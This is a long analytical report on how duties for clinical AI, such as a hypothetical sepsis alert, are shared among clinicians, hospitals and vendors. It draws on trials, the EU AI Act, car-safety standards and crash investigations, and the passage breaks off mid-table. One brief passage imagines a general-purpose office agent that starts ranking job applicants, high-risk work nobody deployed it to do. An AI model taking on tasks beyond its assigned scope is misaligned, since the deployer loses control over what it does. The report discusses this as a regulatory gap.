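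The timing of an AI recommendation may also matter. Research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that doctors deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view, especially if it came with an explanation. That is a reason to have the doctor go first, but *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 doctors and found no significant difference in overall scores. The doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% without AI. They did better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first.

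These findings are compatible, because deferring to the AI is only a mistake when the AI is wrong. The system in the trial scored around 90% alone, so doctors who deferred to it usually benefited. Having the doctor go first also unexpectedly influenced the AI's list of diagnoses, which was supposed to be independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had been given them, and 3% when it hadn't. If the hospital wants a real second opinion, it should withhold the clinician's view from the AI until the AI has answered.

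### Whether skill declines with use

A clinician who can judge an AI system today may be less able to do so after a year of relying on it. This loss of skill would also weaken the fallbacks for the sepsis alert, since most of them involve staff screening patients without the alert.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths. The software ran on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The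 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study wasn't randomised, and something else may have changed over those months. The endoscopists might also have kept their skill but paid less attention on days without the software. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

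A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often an examination found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
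| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced group did better while using the AI but didn't clearly learn from it. The trial was too small to rule out a modest decline, and three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

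Both results could be right. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would miss a decline in detecting the smallest ones, and the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits such a decline. Neither study followed anyone for years. Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry but not established, and a hospital that relies on unaided staff as its fallback should measure how well they perform without the alert.

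### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The most impressive success comes from breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, the work went as follows:

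1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more.

Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the rate of false alarms was about the same. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). That difference could be chance, but the result was enough to show that screening with AI was not substantially worse. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial covered one national programme and one AI system, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

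In this arrangement, the radiologists still looked for cancer in images and did not have to supervise the AI as a separate job. They had the same evidence as the software and could check a marked area by looking at it. The programme mostly used the AI to decide where a second reader would be most useful. It also counted the cancers that surfaced later, so unlike the sepsis hospital, it had feedback on missed cases.

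The trial showed that the combination of the score, the marks and the radiologists' own judgement worked, which is what a hospital most needs to know. Because it compared two complete arrangements, its results don't separate the effects of these three parts, so they don't show that the radiologists were good at catching the AI's mistakes.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports how radiologists in Germany responded to alerts from software with a "safety net". The radiologist reads the examination first, and the software raises an alert only if the radiologist finds nothing and the AI rates the examination as highly suspicious. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, fewer than one per 100 women. They rejected more than half and accepted 1,077,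 which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also had time to consider the alerts, as the median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations that set off the safety net and 16 seconds for those the AI had tagged as normal. After adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher in the AI group than in the control group. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

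Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output points to something the clinician can easily check. Radiologists can look at a marked area in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis of a complicated illness takes nearly as much work as making one. The suggestion is still a hypothesis, though it fits the evidence. The sepsis alert resembles the complicated diagnosis, because a score of 65 doesn't point the clinician to anything specific to check. A vendor could make it more like the mammography software by showing which recent changes in the patient raised the score, so that the clinician could repeat those measurements.

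### When the employer requires staff to follow the output

Participants in these studies were free to reject the AI's advice. An employer can remove that freedom. In the PHASE analysis of the alert for premature babies, removing it placed the software above the doctor. In the earlier example of a ward where 1% of patients have sepsis, only 14% of alarms are correct. If the hospital ordered staff to give antibiotics after every alarm, they would treat about six patients without sepsis for every one with it. A clinician might recognise most of the false alarms but have no authority to withhold the antibiotics. Under Smith and Erwin's rule that authority must accompany accountability, the hospital would be accountable for those treatments.

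The clinician would still have a duty to report information the alert doesn't take into account, such as an allergy the patient has just mentioned. The hospital should also let them stop a plainly dangerous treatment, since no rule written in advance will cover every patient. But it can't fairly blame them for following an instruction it forbade them to question.

Employers can also discourage overrides without forbidding them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI's labels were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra effort. If accepting the sepsis alert takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a call to a consultant, many clinicians will probably accept it. In an opinion article that Sánchez cites, Sokol recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. Asking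 for a reason in both cases would keep the effort equal, and the records would help the hospital find out whether the clinicians or the system are usually right.

### When the AI is the better judge

In some tasks the AI does better than the people who check it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Spitzer and colleagues also found that the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists. By the inequality above, their radiologists must have changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses, but this helps only if the doctor then finds the right one. Models have improved a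 great deal since GPT-4, which makes this problem more common.

The German study shows that a human check can lead to many recalls that find no cancer. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women for further tests although the AI had tagged their mammograms as normal. Twenty of those women, about one in 95, had cancer. Among the 541 women recalled because a radiologist accepted a safety-net alert, 204 had cancer, more than one in three. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15% lower.

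Without a radiologist reading those examinations, the 20 women whose cancers the AI missed would have gone home with a clear result, and a programme with no human reading would lose one way of noticing that the software had begun to fail. Some people would still remove the radiologist, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. The screening programme should decide whether finding 20 cancers justifies nearly 1,900 unnecessary recalls, just as the sepsis hospital should choose its threshold, rather than leave the decision to each radiologist's habits.

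An AI that is more accurate than clinicians on average could still do worse on patients who were rare in its training data, and the clinician may have information that the AI lacks. So the hospital should specify when clinicians ought to override it, such as when the patient is from a group it wasn't tested on, a measurement is faulty or they learn something new at the bedside. In other disagreements, clinicians could ask for a second opinion before overriding it.

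### What duty is fair

In the successful cases, practitioners had their own evidence, could check the output quickly and were free to reject it, and someone else counted the errors that no individual could see. In the experiments that went badly, participants usually had to find a fault in a plausible answer with little to warn them that it was wrong. The table lists a proposed fair duty for each situation, using the sepsis alert as the example.

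| Situation | Fair duty for the clinician | Duty that belongs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician can check the output, has time and authority, and is usually right in disagreements | Decide on treatment and answer for the decision | Hospital: keep the workload low enough for real checks |
| The clinician can't tell when the output is wrong | Examine the patient and act on the findings | Vendor and hospital: measure errors, including missed cases |
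| The clinician lacks time | Respond to the most urgent signs | Hospital: reduce alarms, add staff or suspend the alert |
| The hospital requires staff to follow the alert | Report disagreement; stop a plainly dangerous treatment | Hospital: answer for the rule and its results |
| The alert is usually right in disagreements | Supply missing information; override for agreed reasons | Hospital: choose those reasons and check the results |
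| Unaided skill may be declining | Take part in practice without the alert | Hospital: provide the practice and measure performance |

More than one row can apply on the same ward, since a clinician may be able to check an alarm but not the absence of one. To find out which rows apply, the hospital could compare overrides with later diagnoses and so estimate c and w for its own staff. It could also run exercises using past cases with deliberately wrong scores. If most clinicians miss the errors in these exercises, the hospital has no good reason to expect them to catch such errors on a busy night, and shouldn't assign anyone that duty.

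## Whether duties hold across organisations: laws, standards and contracts

A clinician's duties on the sepsis ward are fair only if the vendor and the hospital carry out theirs. The hospital's chief executive can insist that the hospital does so. RACI relies on such an authority, and STAMP relies on feedback between the parties. But the vendor and the hospital have no common manager, and neither has to tell the other anything unless a law, an industry standard or a contract requires it.

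Without such a requirement, people often assume that someone else will deal with a problem. *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (Widder and Nafus, 2023) draws on interviews with 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Under responsible AI guidelines, engineers are supposed to think about the harm their systems might do, but those interviewed often didn't see this as their job or within their power, since they worked on modules that others would build into something larger. They expected the person before or after them in the supply chain to handle it. A sample this small can't show how common the attitude is. It may come from the way engineers divide software into modules, so that each person can work on one without understanding the rest, rather than from carelessness. Dividing work this way is risky if, as Leveson argues, safety depends on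 how the parts interact.

Even a conscientious organisation may not know who is further along its supply chain. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call this limit the "accountability horizon". The hospital knows its vendor, but perhaps not the cloud company that runs the model or the contractor that labelled the training data, so its control structure would leave them out. Cobbe, Veale and Singh also point out that many organisations depend on services from a few large companies. A hospital that buys from one of these will probably have to accept its standard terms, which may not entitle the hospital to the information it needs.

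### What the EU AI Act requires of each party

Unlike a RACI chart, a law can impose duties on the vendor and the hospital whether or not they agree. The EU AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software that ranks job applicants.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI under Annex I, which covers products with their own EU safety laws. A sepsis alert sold in the EU as a medical device would normally fall under Annex I.

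A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, even if only one copy is on the market. A vendor that sells its first alert in July 2028 could therefore keep selling the same design to other hospitals without meeting the new duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It isn't obvious whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change. The Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people as well as the Act does. It can limit some of the Act's duties there, possibly including the rules on human oversight and the supply chain, but not the deployer's duties.

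The provider (the developer) has the longer list of duties. Before selling a high-risk system, it must use training and test data that meet quality criteria, write technical documentation, run a quality management system and put the product through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. Afterwards, it must monitor the system under a written plan and report serious incidents to the authorities.

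The deployer's main duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The right-hand column applies them to the invented hospital.

| Duty of the deployer | On the sepsis ward |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Use the alert only for the patients it is meant for |
| Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it | Name a clinical lead who can suspend the alert |
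| Keep input data relevant and representative, as far as the deployer controls it | Make sure blood results reach the alert |
| Monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider | Count missed cases and report them |
| Suspend the system if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and tell the provider and the authorities | Suspend the alert if it starts to miss many more cases |
| Report serious incidents, to the provider first | Report a death to which the alert may have contributed |
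| Keep the system's logs for at least six months, if the deployer controls them | Store scores for comparison with later diagnoses |

In STAMP's terms, much of this is feedback, which would give the vendor some of the observability it lacks in an ordinary purchase. But the hospital only has to monitor the alert "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the vendor's manual never mentions missed cases, the hospital could arguably meet its duty by counting only false alarms. A vendor that wants to know about missed cases should therefore use the manual to ask for reports of them. Article 26 also doesn't give the hospital a right to refuse an update, so the hospital would have to negotiate that right.

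### Who makes human oversight possible

The Act divides human oversight between the two organisations. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These abilities are close to Leveson's action, observability and model conditions, although the law requires them only "as appropriate and proportionate".

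The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe this division of responsibility as asymmetric. The provider has the specific duty, while the deployer has only the general duties in Article 26, even though it decides how many patients each clinician sees and how hard it is to reject an alarm. The Pakistani trial of AI-trained doctors suggests that awareness may not be enough. The 2026 amendments also softened the Act's rule on staff training. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support "AI literacy" but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

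Even a faultless RACI matrix does not prove that a hospital oversees its AI system. In its guidance, IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that deployers tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. It recommends evidence of who reviews the output, what they can decide, what should make them intervene, whom they contact next and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

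### When the hospital becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties without meaning to. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways: putting its own name on a high-risk system, making a "substantial modification" to one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

It can be hard to tell when this has happened. Schnurr (2026) works through hypothetical cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. A change is likely to be substantial if it alters the system's purpose or risks and the provider's original conformity assessment didn't anticipate it. The table applies Schnurr's reasoning to the hospital in the sepsis example.

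| What the hospital does | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name on the alert | It becomes the provider, though a contract can share out the work |
| Uses an alert assessed for adults on a children's ward | It probably becomes the provider, because the purpose has changed |
| Retrains the alert with new kinds of patient data | It probably becomes the provider, unless the vendor's assessment covered this |
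| Changes the threshold through the vendor's settings menu | Unclear; it depends on what the vendor's assessment covered |
| Builds a sepsis tool on a general-purpose language model | It becomes the provider if the tool's purpose makes it high-risk |
| Lets doctors summarise notes with a general-purpose chatbot | Unclear; it depends on how closely the summaries support a high-risk use |

Schnurr notes that the vendor can influence these results through the scope of its assessment. If the vendor assesses the alert for a wide range of thresholds, hospitals can adjust the threshold freely within that range. A narrow assessment is less work for the vendor, but a hospital that then changes the threshold may have to assess the system itself. Before buying, a hospital should ask which changes the assessment covers.

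A hospital that becomes the provider needs information that only the original vendor has. The 2026 amendments specify that the vendor must supply adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. They also allow authorities to fine companies that don't cooperate. Letier and van Lamsweerde would recommend this kind of repair. But the vendor doesn't have to hand over its documentation or help if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot could put this prohibition in its terms, and a hospital that built a sepsis tool on the chatbot anyway would have the provider's duties without the vendor's help.

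The Act also requires a company that supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, access and help it will give. The rule exempts free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary templates for these contracts.

Smaller changes may leave nobody with the duty to keep the paperwork accurate. The Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, a customer can fine-tune such a model without legally creating a new one. The customer then has no duty to update the documentation, which implies that the original provider remains responsible, although it didn't make the change and may not know about it. Orrick points out that fine-tuning on new data can give a model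 different biases and risks. Under the realisability rule, the customer would have to either take on the duty or tell the provider what it had done.

### An update that changes someone else's system

In another of Schnurr's cases, every company follows the rules but patients are still at risk. A hospital uses AI systems from four vendors and connects them through its records system. System A estimates each patient's risk before an operation. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and raises an alert if they deteriorate. It uses A's estimate to set its alert threshold, so that low-risk patients trigger fewer false alarms.

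A's vendor then releases a routine update based on more recent patients, which makes its estimates more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of change in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But C's vendor tested C with the old estimates. If the new version of A rates some patients as lower risk, C waits longer before raising an alert for them. C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

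This is the mismatched sepsis update with one more company involved. The vendors of A and C may have no contract with each other and may not know that the hospital has connected their products. Only the hospital deals with both vendors, and it chose to connect their products, so it is the natural owner of the combined system. To carry out that duty, it would need each vendor to give notice before changing what a score means, and time to test C with the new scores. Schnurr points to the Act's rules on supplier agreements and monitoring after sale as the relevant ones, but they apply more easily to a single product than to a chain that a customer has assembled.

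The rules are even harder to apply to agents. Schnurr imagines a general-purpose assistant that can plan and use other software, and that begins to do high-risk work nobody deployed it to do. For example, an office agent told to "help with hiring" might start ranking applicants. Schnurr concludes that Article 25 is poorly suited to such systems because no organisation has decided to change their purpose. One remedy would be to require the deployer to list the tasks an agent may do and block the rest, so that the deployer has made a decision it can be held responsible for.

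### Parts built for an unknown car

Car makers have bought safety-critical parts from other companies for decades. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of cars' electrical and electronic systems, a customer and its supplier sign a "development interface agreement". It names a safety manager on each side, divides the safety work and lists the documents the companies must exchange. Companies often set out the division in a matrix much like RACI, with an extra letter for those who support a task. The supplier accepts its assigned roles by signing, so the contract provides the authority that a shared manager would have within one company.

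A hospital could ask its vendor to sign a similar matrix, but it is buying one copy of a finished product, so it probably has less influence over the vendor than a car maker has over its suppliers. A car maker usually buys parts in large numbers and involves its suppliers while it is still designing the car.

The standard also covers parts that a supplier designs before it knows which car they will go into, such as a microcontroller for many manufacturers. It calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The work goes as follows:

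1. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, including the safety requirements the part will have to meet.
2. It designs and tests the part on those assumptions.
3. It gives the assumptions to the company that builds the part into a car.
4. That company checks them against the real car. If one is false, the companies must change the part or the car, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

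For example, a supplier might assume that a car will react within 100 milliseconds when its brake sensor reports a fault. If the car's software checks for faults only every 250 milliseconds, engineers can find the mismatch on paper before anyone drives the car.

This would suit the sepsis alert better than the agreement would, because the vendor, too, builds its product for customers it doesn't know. The vendor could state its assumptions that patients are adults, staff take blood tests on admission, nurses screen the patients the alert doesn't flag, and the hospital has tested its threshold on the current version. The hospital would have to confirm all four before switching the alert on, and again after every update. Checking the last assumption would have prevented the accident in which the update lowered the scores. In Jackson's terms, the vendor would write down the domain knowledge its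 specification depends on, and the hospital would be responsible for checking it.

The method works less well for a learned component because the vendor can state only the assumptions it knows about. If a model has learned to detect doctors' suspicions from the tests they order, the vendor and the hospital may both be unaware that it depends on those doctors' habits. The hospital would still need to count missed cases to discover this.

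### Two safety cases for one product

ISO 26262 applies to the companies that develop and produce a car, not to those who use it. In health IT, NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes separate standards for manufacturers (DCB0129) and for the organisations that use their systems (DCB0160). Under both standards, the organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, and produce a safety case, which sets out the risks and the evidence that the organisation has dealt with them. A manufacturer can use one safety case for all its customers, but each hospital needs its own because the risks also depend on its patients, staff and other software.

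According to the review, health bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions of these standards, although NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is "legally required". Changes in the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind health bodies fully and to cover IT suppliers. Until such versions are issued, a hospital's strongest leverage over a manufacturer is probably its ability to refuse to buy.

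Hospitals seldom seem to use it. Oskrochi (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, reports the first national count. The researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and 178 of them reported a total of 14,747 technologies in use. (A product used by ten hospitals counts ten times.) Not every organisation could say which ones had safety cases, but those that could gave these results:

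| Safety cases on record | Share of technologies in use |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and deploying organisation's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deploying organisation's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different numbers of organisations answered each question. They also suggest that the two halves of the scheme tend to succeed or fail together. Hospitals had written their own safety case roughly two-thirds of the time when the manufacturer's was on record, but only about one time in 16 when it wasn't. Hospitals may find it hard to assess a product without the manufacturer's analysis, or well-run hospitals may be more likely both to ask for the manufacturer's safety case and to write their own.

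Some replies suggest that hospitals and manufacturers were waiting for each other to act. One organisation wrote that it didn't request the manufacturer's safety case when buying, but that suppliers "should provide this by default". It kept no record of whether they did. This resembles the Milstar launch, where each group thought another was testing the load tape.

The figures don't measure how much danger patients were in, and they cover all kinds of digital technology, not just AI. They could understate compliance if some hospitals had documents they couldn't find. They may also overstate it, because the researchers didn't assess the quality of the safety cases, and some hospitals reuse templates with few changes. A national council of clinical safety officers has argued that old systems with years of trouble-free use are probably less risky. Oskrochi, who sells clinical safety services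 and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, replies that faults can stay hidden for a long time, as when errors in a heart-risk calculator went undiscovered for seven years.

Full compliance is possible, since thirteen organisations reported both safety cases for everything they used, and the largest of them had 50 technologies. However, the same researchers wrote in a further analysis, publicised by BMJ Group in August 2026, that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance. Manufacturers, hospitals and safety officers in NHS England's focus groups likewise found the current mechanisms insufficient. They also identified gaps in how the standards deal with AI, interacting systems and work across organisations, the areas where the standards matter most for a sepsis alert.

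### Safeguards that may not come with the model

A recent dispute about chatbots shows that a company building on someone else's model can be unsure what it has bought. Before the American elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on voters' questions. According to McQue's (2026) NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 13.9% of October's answers on the practicalities of voting were wrong or outdated. The rate for Anthropic's Claude was one in three. Some errors could have prevented people from voting, such as registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

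Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done part of the test through its API, the interface other companies' software uses to reach the model. The non-profit said it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar.

Both statements could be true. The API might lack safeguards that the website has, and those safeguards might do little to correct a wrong deadline. The non-profit made its comparison internally, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was. Researchers who tested five models on election questions in January 2024, also through APIs, acknowledged in a Las Vegas Sun article that the answers can differ from those on the web.

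The difference matters most to companies that use the API. If a local newspaper builds a voting guide on Claude, the newspaper is the integrator, and its readers may not have all the protections that visitors to Anthropic's own site have. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently changed the default instructions for Claude on its website to improve how Claude handles requests for voting advice, but the newspaper's guide wouldn't necessarily benefit from that change. The newspaper could reasonably be responsible for adding safeguards, but only if Anthropic tells it which ones are missing. A car-parts supplier would include this information in its stated assumptions.

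### Where the weight should fall

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that both developers and deployers should have duties. They disagree about who should have more.

BSA's June 2026 paper gives the software industry's case for fitting duties to roles. A developer would describe problems with how it designed and trained a model. The deployer would check that its use fits the intended purpose, arrange human oversight, review the output and handle complaints. BSA argues that this division keeps duties within each company's control and protects customers, because the company best placed to reduce a risk has to do so. It also points to privacy law, which distinguishes the "controller", who decides how and why to process personal data, from the "processor", who handles the data on the controller's instructions.

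The comparison with privacy law is imperfect because a processor follows its customer's instructions, whereas the sepsis vendor decided how to train and test its model before the hospital was involved. BSA also treats what each company knows as fixed by its role, although a contract or a law can change it. If duties depend on what a company already knows, a vendor could avoid them by collecting no data, as it could under the realisability rule.

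Others would regulate mainly the organisations that use AI. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, quotes the think tank Center for Data Innovation as arguing that "operators make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". The same language model may be harmless for drafting menus and dangerous for choosing drug doses, and its developer may not know which use a customer has in mind. The operator also sees the results. Regulating operators therefore focuses on the uses that could hurt people, without burdening developers over every possible use of their models.

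Those who would give developers more responsibility reply that the operator doesn't control some decisions. In NTIA's summary of their case, developers make critical choices early on, have privileged knowledge and may be best placed to manage certain risks. Some respondents to NTIA called for developers to assess risks before release and let outsiders audit their models. A single test by a vendor can also protect all its customers. If the vendor fails to test its alert on patients with kidney disease, each of its 50 customers has to discover the problem separately, and a small hospital may see too few such patients to notice.

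NTIA concludes that developers and deployers should both be accountable. It says developers should tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers should report refinements and actual effects so that developers can adjust the system. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle who should act when either could. A good rule for the sepsis alert would be to give each duty to whoever can prevent the harm for the most patients at the least cost, and to require the other party to supply the necessary information. The vendor would then test for kidney disease, and the hospital would test the threshold on its own patients.

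In the NHS figures, about 75% of the technologies lacked the manufacturer's safety case and 78% lacked the deploying organisation's, so the figures favour neither the developer's side nor the operator's. Moving duties from one side to the other would probably have made little difference while nobody checked whether either had carried them out.

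## Who answers after harm

Courts and accident investigators sometimes check whether organisations carried out their duties, though usually after somebody gets hurt. Their findings make it possible to compare who held which duties beforehand with who later pays compensation, faces punishment or has to explain what happened. The best-documented cases come from driving, recruitment and air travel, so they apply to the sepsis alert only by analogy.

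### The crash in Tempe

The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg happened in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road when the test car, a converted Volvo, hit her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

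| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, first as still and then as moving along the next lane | Looking down |
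| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle directly in the car's path; can no longer steer around her; begins a one-second pause | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

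The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. The driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second pause because a false alarm might make the car brake violently for no reason. The driver was supposed to handle the emergency during the pause, but the software gave no warning until it was over. If the hardest braking the software allowed (7 m/s²) couldn't prevent a collision, the car wouldn't brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also turned off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests.

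A rough calculation shows that the sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop gently, but the software lost that time. A car travelling at speed v must decelerate at v²/2d to stop within distance d. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, so it needed to decelerate at only about 2.7 m/s², far below the limit. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it had about 22 metres left and needed to decelerate at more than 8 m/s².

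The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening looking down towards the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

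It also listed contributing factors, three of which were Uber's. The company had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. A camera in the car recorded the driver, but Uber rarely checked the footage. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), it had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

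### Who answered for Tempe

Ryan and colleagues list these findings alongside each party's duties and the legal outcome. The table below leaves out their row on the emergency services, which responded well.

| Finding | Party | Legal duty | Contributed to the crash | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Safety driver | Yes | Yes | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Limited monitoring of the driver | Uber | None | Yes | Not tested |
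| Inadequate analysis of risk | Uber | None known | Yes | Not tested |
| Automated braking turned off | Uber | None known | Yes | Not tested |
| Lack of safety culture | Uber | None known | Yes | Not tested |
| Crossing outside a crosswalk | Pedestrian | Yes | Yes | None |
| Lack of state and federal oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | None available | Yes | None |

Four of the seven causal contributions are attributed to Uber, and no court ruled on any of those four. In 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office announced that it would not bring criminal charges against Uber (*Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025). Uber settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity to test important questions of civil liability. The driver pleaded guilty in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

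Punishment therefore matched known legal duties more closely than it matched the causes of the crash. The driver had a clear duty to watch the road, but Ryan and colleagues knew of no law that specifically required Uber to follow good practice. Uber may still have owed Herzberg a duty, since a civil court might have decided that ordinary care required a second person in the car. Her family would have had to prove this without the NTSB's reports, which US law bars as evidence in civil suits for damages. Like an analyst using CAST, the NTSB doesn't assign blame.

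Some writers think the driver took too much of the blame. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that she was the only party prosecutors indicted, although the NTSB's chair described the crash as the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that hadn't put safety first. It suggests that she had too little support to be morally responsible for the crash. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) argues that the law's expectations of her were unrealistic, given decades of research on how people come to trust automation.

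This argument is persuasive about the difficulty of staying alert for hours while nothing happens. It is much less persuasive about streaming a television show on her phone, which the driver could easily have avoided and could fairly be held responsible for. Uber decided to rely on one person to keep watch, so it should answer for whether one person could do that reliably. Porter and colleagues warn that when one party becomes a scapegoat, others escape sanction. Whether or not the driver deserved her conviction, Uber's decisions were never tested in court.

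### A jury that divided the fault

A Florida jury examined Tesla's part in a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

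In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put 33% of the fault on Tesla, which leaves 67% for McGee. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* gives the damages:

| | Total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
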